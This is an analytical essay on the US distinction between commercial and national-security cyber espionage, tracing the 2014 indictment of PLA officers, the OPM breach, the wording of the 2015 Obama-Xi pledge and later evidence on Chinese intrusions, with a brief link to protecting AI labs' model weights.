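# Commercial and National-Security Cyber Espionage: The 2015 Pledges and Private AI Labs

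## The difference between commercial and national-security espionage

Cyber espionage is the secret copying of information from another party's computers or networks without damaging them. States routinely do it to one another, and they also do it to private companies. The United States classifies it by purpose. In national-security espionage, a state collects information to inform its own decisions on defence, foreign policy or security. In commercial espionage, a state collects information to give companies or an industry a competitive advantage, often by taking trade secrets, which are business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect.

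In September 2015 the United States and China each pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking in order to give companies a competitive edge. Two months later, the G20 leaders adopted almost the same wording for every country. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. According to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, both presidents tacitly recognised that such spying was still expected, but neither explained where one kind of hacking ended and the other began.

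That omission has become important for artificial intelligence. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its model weights, the numbers that training produces, are among its most closely guarded possessions, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If states ever agreed to limit what such companies build, they would need verification, which means checking that each party is keeping the agreement. Much of the evidence would be on private firms' computers, and a suspicious government might break into them to look. It would say that it was protecting its security, but the firm and the firm's own government might well consider the break-in a theft of trade secrets.

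### Copying and damaging

*Shades of Grey*, a policy paper on cyber intelligence (Broeders and Kavanagh, 2023), separates espionage, which gathers information for political decision-makers, from covert action, which aims to affect the other side through sabotage, subversion or influence. Its examples of sabotage include Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, and NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through companies in 2017.

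Espionage can be hard to distinguish from sabotage on a live network. An intruder who wants to read files may need the same foothold as one who wants to destroy them, so a defender who discovers it often cannot tell which the intruder intends. Reading files may also be preparation for destroying them later. Some analysts consider this ambiguity dangerous in itself, because the victim may respond to the worse possibility. States also lack a shared definition of intelligence. When United Nations members tried to define it for peacekeeping missions, their submissions conflicted so badly that they dropped the attempt and coined the term "peacekeeping-intelligence" instead.

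### What the law says in peacetime

No general treaty bans espionage. The law of armed conflict deals fairly clearly with wartime spying, but peacetime spying has long been a gap, and a collection of essays from 1962 called international law "remarkably oblivious" to it. According to Broeders and Kavanagh, scholars now hold three main views:

- Espionage is lawful.
- Espionage is not unlawful in itself, but the method may be, particularly if it violates sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory.
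- General international law already prohibits espionage, as a violation of sovereignty or, where it involves coercion, as unlawful intervention in another state's affairs.

Most writers on cyber espionage take the middle position, as does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, edited by Michael Schmitt. It defines cyber espionage as any act, done clandestinely or under false pretences, that uses cyber capabilities to gather or try to gather information. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the way a state carries it out might.

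International law on espionage has stayed thin partly because customary law develops from what states openly do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Spies work in secret and their governments decline to confirm the work, so there is little open practice. Even governments that publicly denounce an intrusion rarely name the rule it broke. France went a little further in 2019, when its armed forces ministry wrote that cyber espionage is not illegal as such but may infringe international law when linked with an internationally wrongful act. Most other states have avoided the subject, so the debate over whether an intrusion breaches sovereignty is mainly among lawyers.

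Domestic law is much clearer. Taking confidential data without permission is almost always a crime in the country that suffers it, whatever the thief's motive. States punish foreign agents for conduct that their own agencies practise abroad. Commercial and national-security espionage both break criminal law, so the criminal codes do not supply the American distinction between them. A few scholars argue that the distinction has some basis in international law, because state-sponsored economic espionage can amount to coercion without force and so breach the rule against intervention. Most cyber espionage does not meet that test, and the argument is not settled law.

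The same uncertainty affects arms control. National technical means are a state's own collection tools for verification, such as satellites and signals interception. It is unsettled whether hacking counts as one of them. A government could argue that hacking is signals interception with newer equipment. But a satellite photographs from orbit and an antenna picks up the signals that reach it, whereas a hacker enters a machine on another state's territory, which is why lawyers disagree about sovereignty.

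### Two cases and the American line

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese People's Liberation Army. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes the charges as the first against known state actors for hacking. The charges covered the years 2006 to 2014 and named a trade union and five companies or groups of subsidiaries as victims.

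| Victim | What the intruders allegedly took | Dealings with China at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (nuclear power) | Design specifications for pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing; senior managers' e-mails | Building four power plants in China; negotiating terms, including technology transfer, with a state-owned firm |
| SolarWorld's US subsidiaries (solar panels) | Thousands of files on cash flow, production, costs and legal advice | Trade litigation; US finding that Chinese makers had sold below fair value |
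| U.S. Steel | Names and descriptions of company computers | Trade cases against Chinese steel firms, one of them state-owned |
| Allegheny Technologies (metals) | Network credentials for virtually every employee | Joint venture and trade dispute with the same state-owned firm |
| United Steelworkers (union) | Senior staff e-mails on strategy in trade disputes | Public campaigns over Chinese trade practices |
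| Alcoa (aluminium) | Thousands of e-mails and attachments | Newly announced partnership with another state-owned firm |

These are accusations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent. The thirty-one counts included one of economic espionage and one of trade secret theft. The largest group, fourteen counts, charged the officers with transmitting code intended to damage protected computers. The published summary, however, describes stolen files and planted malware but no wrecked machines. Prosecutors can evidently charge as damage what a definition of espionage would treat as copying.

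Eric Holder, then Attorney General, explained the policy behind the case, saying that the hacking appeared to have "no reason other than to advantage state-owned companies and other interests in China" (*Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*). He added that the United States does not collect intelligence to give its own companies a competitive advantage. *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reported that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. In a statement carried by Research & Development World, China's Foreign Ministry called the charges "fabricated facts" and said that the Chinese government and military had never taken part in the cybertheft of trade secrets. China contested the evidence but did not claim a right to steal for its companies.

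A year later the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records, disclosed two thefts. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) reports that the first may have exposed data on about 4.2 million current and former federal employees, and that the second took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of those 21.5 million, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest had married or lived with an applicant. About 1.1 million of the records included fingerprints. The intruders reportedly got in with the credentials of a worker at a private contractor. Such files could help a foreign intelligence service recruit informants or unmask officers working under cover.

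This theft did more harm to the state, yet American intelligence officials treated it as ordinary spying. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said he did not think the United States would "hesitate for a moment" if it had the same opportunity. That September he told the House Intelligence Committee that the theft was not an attack, because the intruders had not destroyed or manipulated data. Nextgov's *Intelligence Chief* (2015) quotes him calling it "a passive intelligence collection activity -- just as we do".

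The two cases drew different responses because American policy was to prosecute theft for commercial gain and to answer collection for national security with counterintelligence, meaning catching the spies and guarding the files better. A senior American official had explained the distinction to China in July 2013, a month after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed American surveillance. The official said that all countries gather intelligence, but none should steal intellectual property to benefit its businesses.

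### Why others reject or blur the line

Days before the 2015 pledge, China's president, Xi Jinping, said in a speech in Seattle that commercial cybertheft and hacking against government networks were both crimes that should be punished under law and treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015) took this as a sign that he still equated the two, but read the pledge itself as apparent Chinese acceptance of the American distinction. If unauthorised entry is what matters, as the speech implied, the personnel theft would be at least as wrong as the steel cases, and an American intrusion into a foreign ministry would be no better than either.

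State ownership causes a further difficulty. The American distinction depends on a government being separate from the companies it might help. In the 2014 case, the suspected beneficiaries belonged to the Chinese state. The indictment alleges that Unit 61398 assigned one of the officers to do programming work for a state-owned steel firm, including a "secret" database of corporate intelligence on the iron and steel industries. A government that owns its steelmakers, or directs their investment, can say that it collected the information for its own decisions. The United States replies that the foreign competitor suffers the same loss whoever owns the company that benefits, and Holder accordingly included state-owned companies among the beneficiaries he condemned. This position is coherent, but it asks states with large public sectors to accept a rule whose categories come from an economy of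 private firms.

Many governments also count economic strength as part of security, and the more broadly a government defines security, the less a ban on commercial espionage forbids. Holder told reporters that American economic security and the ability to compete were "directly linked to our national security", in the same speech that condemned spying for economic advantage. Burke argues that the United States conflated economic and national security more openly under Donald Trump's first administration, and that this gave China additional justification for new commercial espionage. He also suggests that Chinese leaders may see the theft of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, as a matter of national security and therefore outside their promise. He offers this only as one possible explanation of China's conduct.

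### Four questions for placing an intrusion

An intrusion can be called "commercial" because of its purpose, what it takes, who receives the material, or its effect on competition. These four criteria give the same answer in the clearest cases, but in 2014 and 2015 their answers matched only in part.

The United States distinguishes the two kinds of espionage by purpose. Presidential Policy Directive 28, issued in January 2014, allowed the collection of foreign trade secrets to protect national security but not to help American companies, so the same document could be a proper or improper target depending on why it was taken. The White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* later withdrew part of the directive, after an executive order of October 2022 replaced its safeguards for personal information. Outsiders seldom see the purpose directly. The American case against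 the five officers relied on timing, because the first deceptive e-mail reached Alcoa about three weeks after the company announced its Chinese partnership. Observers inferred that the personnel files were taken for espionage partly because the data never appeared for sale among criminals.

The stolen data can suggest a different motive. Westinghouse's pipe specifications are clearly trade secrets, unlike the union's e-mails, which concerned strategy in trade disputes. A trade ministry preparing its own policy might want those e-mails as much as any steelmaker would, and the union sold no competing product. Computer names from U.S. Steel and passwords from Allegheny Technologies are almost no help in determining motive, since any intruder would want them to get further into the network. The personnel files look far more like a spy service's target, although a criminal could also have used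 them for identity theft.

The evidence about who received the stolen material is weaker than the press conference implied. The Justice Department's summary repeatedly says that the material would have been useful to Chinese competitors, but apart from the database built for the steel firm, it does not trace particular files from the officers to a company. If the company is state-owned, even a documented transfer would leave room for argument about whether the espionage was commercial. In the personnel case, the Congressional Research Service was still discussing in July 2015 what might happen "if" the data were in Chinese hands.

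The effect on competition matters most to the victim, and it need not follow from the thief's purpose. A firm whose designs leak may lose its lead even if the thief wanted them only for a defence ministry. A theft for commercial ends may also achieve nothing; the Justice Department's summary describes advantages that a competitor could have gained but does not quantify any actual gain. The personnel theft had no evident effect on competition, but its victims included contractors, and experts warned that the data could help hackers write convincing fraudulent e-mails. If someone had used such e-mails to enter a contractor's network and pass its designs to a rival, an intrusion that began as ordinary intelligence-gathering would have ended as commercial espionage, and nothing in the original break-in would have revealed the change.

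## The 2015 US–China understanding, clause by clause

By early 2015 the United States had explained its distinction between commercial and national-security espionage to China and indicted five Chinese officers for ignoring it. But American officials had made no headway in persuading allies or adversaries to adopt the distinction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*. That September, after several weeks of American threats to punish Chinese companies, China agreed to it in the Americans' own words.

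### From the sanctions order to the summit

On 1 April 2015 President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13694* (White House, 2015), which let the Treasury freeze the American assets of foreign hackers and their accomplices and barred them from entering the country. It covered significant thefts of trade secrets "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". A separate clause covered people and companies abroad that received or used trade secrets they knew had been stolen by hacking. A steelmaker that had never broken into a network could therefore have its American assets frozen for using secrets that others had stolen. In either case the theft had to pose a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

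The order had an effect even though the Treasury had not designated any person or company under it six months later, as Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) noted for Congress in *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*. On 30 August, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House was drawing up possible sanctions against Chinese state-owned firms and individuals that had profited from stolen American secrets. Glaser and Vitello (2016), in *Xi’s First State Visit to US*, wrote that officials timed the leak to force action before Xi's visit. Susan Rice, Obama's National Security Adviser, was in Beijing around the same time and apparently warned that the summit would suffer if China did nothing about the thefts.

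Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, head of the Communist Party's commission for political and legal affairs, as a special envoy. From 9 to 12 September Meng met Rice and the heads of Homeland Security and the FBI. Officials from the State Department, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies also took part, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). Fortune (2015), citing the *Washington Post*, reported that an all-night meeting had produced "substantial agreement" and that the administration had put the sanctions on hold. But another anonymous official told Reuters that the two sides had not settled the sanctions question and mainly wanted to avoid spoiling the visit.

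Obama kept up the pressure in public, telling a meeting of chief executives on 16 September that Chinese theft of trade secrets was "an act of aggression" and that he was ready to take "countervailing actions", Fortune reported. Meanwhile, China had arrested a handful of hackers, reportedly at American urging. On 22 September Xi told the *Wall Street Journal* that his government neither stole commercial secrets nor encouraged Chinese companies to do so. Three days later the two presidents announced their agreement in Washington.

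### What each phrase covers

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit records the commitment that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the "cyber-enabled theft" of intellectual property. Intellectual property here includes "trade secrets or other confidential business information", and the commitment covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two countries issued no joint statement on the visit as a whole, but the Congressional Research Service reports that they negotiated identical text on cyber security and published it separately. The understanding is a political commitment and creates no legal obligation.

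Just Security's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* traced the wording to a norm that Christopher Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, had presented to Congress that May. Many commentators had instead expected a promise not to attack critical infrastructure in peacetime. Glaser and Vitello list such a promise among the results, but the fact sheet contains none. It only welcomes a United Nations experts' report that discusses norms of behaviour.

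"Conduct or knowingly support" covers hacking by a government's own units and hacking by others that it deliberately helps. It does not cover hackers whom a government knows about but leaves alone. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, would have preferred "conduct or knowingly tolerate", because the agreed words do not rule out what The Daily Beast quoted him as calling "looking the other way at rogue elements". Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, and asked in return that China not sponsor such hacking and that it cooperate against private hackers when it learned of them.

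This gap is wide because soldiers and private hackers in China were not clearly separate groups. Segal, in *Attribution, Proxies, and U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, cites an investigation that found overlap between the Chinese military and freelance groups, and he worried that the agreement would encourage China to rely more on freelancers. A freelancer acting on orders would fall under "support" if anyone could prove the orders. The text is less clear about an officer who steals designs after hours and sells them, because he works for the government but his superiors may not know about the theft.

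"Cyber-enabled theft" limits the promise to one method. A government that bribes an engineer to smuggle out paper blueprints, or plants an employee in a rival firm, does not break it. An engineer who copies files to a memory stick on a spy's instructions is a borderline case, since he uses a computer but nobody has hacked anything. The phrase also excludes pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, which the two governments covered in a separate promise not to require technology transfer as a condition of doing business. The fact sheet does not define theft, but the April order defines misappropriation as taking something by improper means, without permission or under false pretences.

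The phrase "trade secrets or other confidential business information" is the broadest of the four. It plainly covers price lists and negotiating plans, which lawyers do not usually count as intellectual property and which might fail the legal test for a trade secret. It would also cover most of what the intruders allegedly took in the 2014 case. A frontier lab's model weights would qualify too, so a government that copied them could not defend itself by arguing that the phrase does not cover them.

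This phrase does not cover all data held by private companies. An intruder who copies a hotel chain's guest list to learn where foreign officials are staying has taken personal data, which the April order mentions but the understanding does not. The phrase does not cover government files either, so the theft of the American personnel records would not have broken the promise.

### The purpose clause

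The last phrase, on intent, decides most cases. A government may steal a manufacturer's designs to build a weapon for its own army, or read a company's e-mails to prepare its diplomats for trade talks, without any intent to help a company compete. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, wrote on Lawfare, a national-security law site, that both countries steal commercial secrets and that the American exception covers national security "broadly conceived". Governments can also have military reasons for entering a company's network, a point made in a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. They may want access that they could use in a conflict or for coercion.

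The text does not address mixed motives. Suppose a defence ministry steals the design of a radar component and passes it to a state-owned contractor, which uses it in missiles and also in cars for export. The ministry wanted better missiles but may have welcomed the exports too. The fact sheet does not require commercial advantage to be the main or only intent, so whether this is a breach depends on how strictly it is read. The clause concerns the intent behind the theft, so a ministry that took the design purely for defence and gave it to a carmaker a year later could argue that it had kept its word. The carmaker could still face sanctions under the April order if it knew where the design came from, because that order also covers recipients, which the understanding does not.

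It is also unclear which companies count. One analyst told The Daily Beast that China might read "companies or commercial sectors" as leaving out state-owned firms that it considered vital to the national interest. The Chinese text makes that reading harder. In the version published as China Daily's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), the word for companies is *qiye*, which also appears in the ordinary Chinese term for a state-owned enterprise. But the Chinese is narrower than the English in another respect. Translated literally, it forbids theft that would put a government's "own" companies or commercial sectors in a favourable competitive position, and the English has no such qualifier. A government that stole secrets for a foreign business partner would therefore break the English text but arguably not the Chinese one.

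The two presidents gave two further versions at the press conference, recorded in the transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015).

| Version | Conduct the governments renounced | Purpose that brings a theft under the promise |
|---|---|---|
| English fact sheet | Conducting or knowingly supporting cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property | Giving competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors |
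| Chinese outcome list | The same, with a verb form closer to "must not" than "will not" | Giving a competitive advantage to the government's own companies or commercial sectors |
| Obama, speaking | The same as the fact sheet | "For commercial advantage" |
| Xi, through an interpreter | Engaging in or knowingly supporting online theft of intellectual property | None stated |

Obama's shorter phrase does not specify who must gain. If a finance ministry stole a supplier's lowest acceptable price to pay less for aircraft, it would gain a commercial advantage without helping any company compete. His words seem to forbid this, but the fact sheet does not. He was probably only summarising the agreed text, and the text both governments published is the better guide to what they promised.

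Taken literally, Xi's version is the strictest, because it bans online theft of intellectual property for any reason, including defence. Hardly anyone thought he was giving up military espionage, but his omission of the purpose clause made some observers doubt whether he had accepted the American distinction.

Every version of the pledge that includes a purpose depends on evidence that outsiders seldom see. The best evidence would be an order to the hackers, or proof that the files reached a competitor. Goldsmith returned to this problem in 2016, when American officials were describing continued Chinese intrusions. He called the pledge "narrow and vague" and wrote that the public could not tell whether China's government was behind the operations or had intended to help Chinese firms.

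### The dialogue, the hotline and the lack of verification

The rest of the cyber agreement concerns cooperation against crime. Each government agreed to respond promptly to the other's requests for information or help about malicious activity. Each would also cooperate with requests to investigate, collect electronic evidence and stop attacks coming from its territory, and would report the results "as appropriate". This cooperation had to be consistent with national laws. Goldsmith thought this condition gave either side, especially China, an easy way to avoid cooperating.

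A ministerial dialogue would review how quickly and how well each side answered these requests. China would appoint a minister-level official to lead its team, and the US Attorney General and Secretary of Homeland Security would lead the American one. The two governments agreed to hold the first dialogue before the end of 2015 and two a year after that. They also planned a hotline for disputes over particular requests and a separate group of senior experts on norms of state behaviour.

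Attorney General Loretta Lynch, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson and Chinese state councillor Guo Shengkun chaired the first meeting in Washington on 1 and 2 December. According to Glaser and Vitello, the participants agreed on guidelines for requesting help and procedures for the hotline, and planned a joint exercise for spring 2016. Segal pointed out that the lists in the fact sheet mention neither the Chinese military nor the American defence and state departments. The Chinese military, whose officers the United States had indicted, therefore had no announced role in the talks.

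The understanding has no way to verify compliance. The dialogue could establish that China had taken six weeks to answer a request, but not whether a Chinese unit had stolen from an American company. The governments agreed on no inspections, no neutral investigator and no standard of proof for attribution, the process of working out who carried out an intrusion. Segal expected the agreement to stall over this, with China disputing the evidence and the United States unwilling to reveal all of it. In *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, Kohne, Kho and Turetsky (2015), lawyers at the firm Akin Gump, similarly expected American companies, forensic experts and intelligence agencies to judge China's conduct, and noted that Washington might withhold its proof to protect its sources.

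Private security companies partly filled the gap. Just Security reported that Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike had offered his company's data on intrusions as a way of "validating this agreement". Such companies can count break-ins and often identify the group responsible, but they are much less likely to learn what happens to the stolen files. Goldsmith had argued before the summit that no cyber agreement with China would be worth much without verification, because "anonymity is a norm destroyer" (emptywheel's *Did the OPM Hack Fix Jack Goldsmith’s Anonymity Problem?* reproduces the passage). Better attribution has weakened that argument since he first made it, but only on the question of who stole the files.

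The only enforcement was unilateral, by the United States. Obama said at the press conference that he would watch whether actions followed words, and that sanctions remained available against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively". The understanding therefore did not pardon earlier thefts, and the United States could still sanction Chinese companies that had already benefited from stolen secrets.

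### Similar pledges to American allies

Burke writes that several American allies tried to copy the US–China arrangement within weeks. Britain got a deal that autumn, which the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, described as similar to the American one. The foundation expected Germany to sign its own during 2016, whereas World Politics Review's *Expanding International Norms After the U.S.-China Cybertheft Agreement* reported that Britain and Germany had both "quickly reached similar agreements".

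These agreements are some evidence of China's position. If Xi had made the promise only to get through one state visit, he had little reason to repeat it to governments that had not threatened him with sanctions. But repeating it required little of China, which had always denied stealing secrets for its companies, and each new agreement left the same question about intent unanswered.

### What Xi conceded

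Goldsmith, the first prominent sceptic, argued the day after the summit that the American distinction appeared only in the White House's account. He said that Xi had opposed the theft of commercial secrets in general terms, as Chinese spokesmen had done for years, and had left out the clause about helping companies. He suspected that China had merely let the Americans publish their own position. A day later he withdrew much of this in *Correction/Update* (Goldsmith 2015), whose full title includes the words "did accept the American formulation", and credited Segal with pointing out what he had missed. The Chinese outcome list contains the clause about helping companies, so his original textual objection fails.

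Even with that correction, a second objection to the clause remains. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* observed that the clause restated what both governments already claimed, since neither admitted to such theft. China could accept it without admitting anything or announcing any change, and in return the United States kept sanctions on hold. The institute thought that without work on compliance the norm would be "merely window dressing".

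The pledge surprised Segal, who had long argued that China saw no difference between stealing military secrets and stealing business plans, because both built up national power. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, had summed up the weakness of the American case as "Look, you spy, we spy, but you steal the wrong stuff." After the summit, Segal thought it likely that Beijing had accepted a norm against theft to benefit individual firms. He was impressed that Xi himself had made the commitment, because earlier denials had come from lower officials.

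Glaser and Vitello report that some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for accepting Obama's distinction, evidently because they thought he had given something away. That criticism is hard to explain if the promise was empty. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the December dialogue also repeated the full purpose clause, more than two months after the visit that the threat of sanctions had endangered.

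Commentators disagree more about why China changed its position. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the sanctions threat "seemed to have worked". Goldsmith doubted that sanctions alone could explain a real change, because they were small compared with American losses and China could hurt American firms in return. He suggested that Obama had threatened more than sanctions, citing Obama's remark to the chief executives that many countries would have "significant problems" if the United States went on the offensive. He also suspected that the United States had made concessions on other issues. He offered no direct evidence for either idea, and the reports from September 2015 support only the sanctions threat. Burke records a different possibility, that the promise suited Xi's campaign against corruption in the military and his wish for quieter, more skilful hacking, in which case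 China may have given up little that it wanted to keep.

China accepted the American wording, and with it the idea that theft for companies is a distinct wrong. It gave much less sign of accepting that spying on governments is normal, an idea Xi's Seattle speech had contradicted. After the December dialogue, the state news agency Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the theft of the American personnel files to be a criminal case rather than a state-sponsored attack. The report is weak evidence of Chinese doctrine, because a government would be unlikely to admit to the theft in any case. Still, China did not agree with American officials that such spying was ordinary.

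## Chinese intrusions after the 2015 understanding

After the understanding, outsiders observed Chinese hackers breaking into fewer foreign companies than in early 2014. But the decline began more than a year before Xi made his promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

The two governments had not agreed on a means of verification, so early judgements depended on what companies and intelligence agencies happened to notice. A few days after the summit, Clapper told Senator John McCain that he was "somewhat of a sceptic". That November Bill Evanina, the American counterintelligence chief, said he had "no indication" from American companies of any change in Chinese espionage, according to the Observer Research Foundation. But some security companies had by then recorded a drop in attacks.

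### What FireEye counted

The following June, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) measured the drop. FireEye was an American security company that investigated break-ins and monitored networks for its customers, and its Mandiant unit had publicly exposed Unit 61398 in 2013. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in support of Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 "network compromises", meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. American organisations suffered 182 of them, and organisations in 25 other countries suffered the other 80. One victim was a privately held Chinese conglomerate.

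FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. These figures probably include every intrusion still under way in a given month, not just new break-ins, because otherwise a few months like April 2014 would account for the total of 262 intrusions over more than three years. The decline could therefore mean that hackers were breaking in less often or that defenders were removing them sooner.

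FireEye dated the start of the decline in Chinese intrusions to mid-2014. It saw a further drop before Xi's visit to Washington and suggested that China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity during the summit. NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* reported a fall of 90 per cent over two years, with the sharpest drop in the summer of 2015. The two accounts are compatible, but newspaper readers could easily have mistaken the summer drop for the whole decline and credited it to the agreement.

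Chinese intrusions continued after the understanding. From September 2015 to June 2016, FireEye observed 13 groups entering corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. FCW compared this with the 60 to 70 Chinese groups that FireEye had tracked in 2013. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because the 13 do not include groups that were active in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region in the same months.

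The pledge was not to steal intellectual property, so what the intruders did inside those networks matters more than how many there were. FireEye listed ten episodes from this period and did not report seeing business files leave the victim's network in any of them, though it may have missed some transfers. In most, the intruders collected passwords or installed a backdoor, a hidden way to return. In two, they packed up files, apparently ready to send. One set, from an American technology company, concerned navigational software, and the other, from a European consulting firm, concerned technology used in American military projects. Three groups also entered four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, but FireEye saw no theft there. An intruder who has taken only passwords has arguably not broken the pledge yet.

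### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye named three causes: Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and pressure from the American government. It called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years. The dates help separate these causes, but only roughly.

Public exposure alone does not explain the timing of the decline well. Mandiant published its report on Unit 61398 in February 2013, but the monthly count of intrusions was above 70 in April 2014. FireEye also had an interest in this explanation. According to NDTV, Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, said embarrassment over his company's report was one of the causes. Exposure did change how some hackers worked. One group replaced many of its tools after a report in late 2014 described one of them, but it went on hacking.

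The May 2014 indictment of the five officers fits the timing better, since it came just before the decline began. *U.S. Indicts Three Chinese For Alleged Cyberattacks on Moody's, Siemens* (Viswanatha, 2017) reported that officials still claimed in 2017 that publicising the officers' conduct had helped to curb it. However, they were defending their own policy, and FireEye found no coordinated change across the groups. One group that attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States kept the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016, so if the indictment deterred the Chinese military, it did not deter every group.

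Sanctions cannot explain the start of the decline, because Obama signed the order authorizing them only in April 2015, but they may explain part of the sharp drop that summer. The press did not report the plan to sanction Chinese companies until 30 August, so any earlier effect must have come from the order itself or from preparations for the summit. A temporary lull for the summit cannot fully explain the decline either, because the count was still very low eight months after Xi went home.

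Some causes of the decline in commercial theft may have had little to do with the United States. Xi was centralising China's hacking forces, and at the end of 2015 he placed military cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force. The Observer Research Foundation points out that the wider reforms, which included cutting 300,000 troops, aimed to prepare the armed forces for war, a goal that stealing for companies does not serve. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began after he took power in late 2012, also targeted officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends. If officers had been hacking companies on the side for pay, the campaign would have reduced commercial theft without Beijing deciding to accept the American distinction between commercial and national-security espionage.

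The decline may also have been partly an illusion. Some security firms saw the source of attacks shift from the military to hackers affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If those hackers were harder to detect than the soldiers they replaced, investigators would have recorded fewer break-ins even if the hackers stole just as much. John Carlin, the Justice Department's head of national security, accepted in June 2016 that attacks had become fewer but more focused. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, said in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that the company was no longer seeing data theft "at such a volume as before". Her statement is some evidence that theft really fell, but it covers only thefts that FireEye could detect.

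There is more evidence that the pledge had an effect than FireEye's chart suggests. Rob Joyce, a National Security Agency official who had been the White House's cyber security coordinator, said in November 2018 that the pledge had "had a marked impact". The Washington Times (2018) reported his remarks along with those of Alperovitch, whose company CrowdStrike had seen related attacks drop by more than 90 per cent in the months after the deal. CrowdStrike and FireEye reported falls of about the same size but dated them differently, presumably because they had different customers and counted different things. Most likely, the indictment and the Chinese reforms started the decline, and the threat of sanctions and the pledge deepened it. No published data can settle how much each contributed.

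### What a count of break-ins leaves out

Security companies see the networks of organisations that buy their products or call them in after an attack. FireEye acknowledged that its view varied by region with its customer base, but thought it still gave a reasonable picture. A hacker who moved from a large manufacturer with expensive monitoring to its small supplier could disappear from the data while stealing the same drawings.

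Attributing an intrusion to a group in China does not show who ordered it. FireEye's 72 groups included government and military units, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals, and the company doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. The pledge covers only theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports, so it may not apply to some of the 262 compromises.

Intent is even harder to establish. FireEye inferred a group's motive from the people and organisations it targeted, the data it took and the subjects of its deceptive e-mails. This works when hackers target a foreign ministry, but much less well when they take navigational technology, which FireEye gave as an example of data that could equally serve military, security and economic ends. The company said that it could not firmly classify such an intrusion without knowing what the thieves did with the data,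 which outsiders seldom learn. Even a perfect count of Chinese intrusions would therefore not show how many violated the 2015 pledge.

At the second meeting of the official dialogue, in June 2016, the two governments declared their joint exercise a success, and in August China's Ministry of Public Security announced that the hotline was working. These steps concerned cooperation against cybercrime and did not test compliance with the pledge.

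### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

The first detailed public allegation of theft after the pledge came in November 2017, when prosecutors in Pittsburgh unsealed charges against three men from a Guangzhou company known as Boyusec. U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* calls it a "purported" security company. Two of the men were founders and shareholders, and the third had been an employee. The indictment names three victims:

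- Moody's Analytics, a financial research company, where the hackers allegedly set a prominent employee's e-mail to forward itself to accounts they controlled, and read it in 2013 and 2014.
- Siemens, the German engineering group, which allegedly lost about 407 gigabytes of commercial data on energy, technology and transport in 2015.
- Trimble, an American company that was developing satellite navigation to make location data on mobile devices more accurate. It allegedly lost at least 275 megabytes between December 2015 and March 2016.

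Of the three, only the Trimble theft clearly took place after the pledge, beginning within about three months of it. The stolen files included trade secrets, and prosecutors said that hundreds of the files would have helped a competitor build a similar product without spending millions of dollars on research. This was commercial theft, judging by the material and its possible effect on competition. But as Viswanatha noted, prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether the men had any connection to the Chinese government. They charged a conspiracy to steal trade secrets, which is a crime whether or not a state is involved, whereas in 2014 they had also charged the officers with economic espionage. If the allegations are true, somebody in China kept stealing for commercial gain after September 2015, but the charges do not establish that China broke its pledge.

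In March 2018, the Trump administration directly accused China of conducting and supporting intrusions into American companies' networks. The accusation was based on an investigation by the US Trade Representative under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. According to a presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018), the intrusions gave the Chinese government access to trade secrets, technical data, negotiating positions and internal business communications, and support China's "science and technology advancement, military modernization, and economic development".

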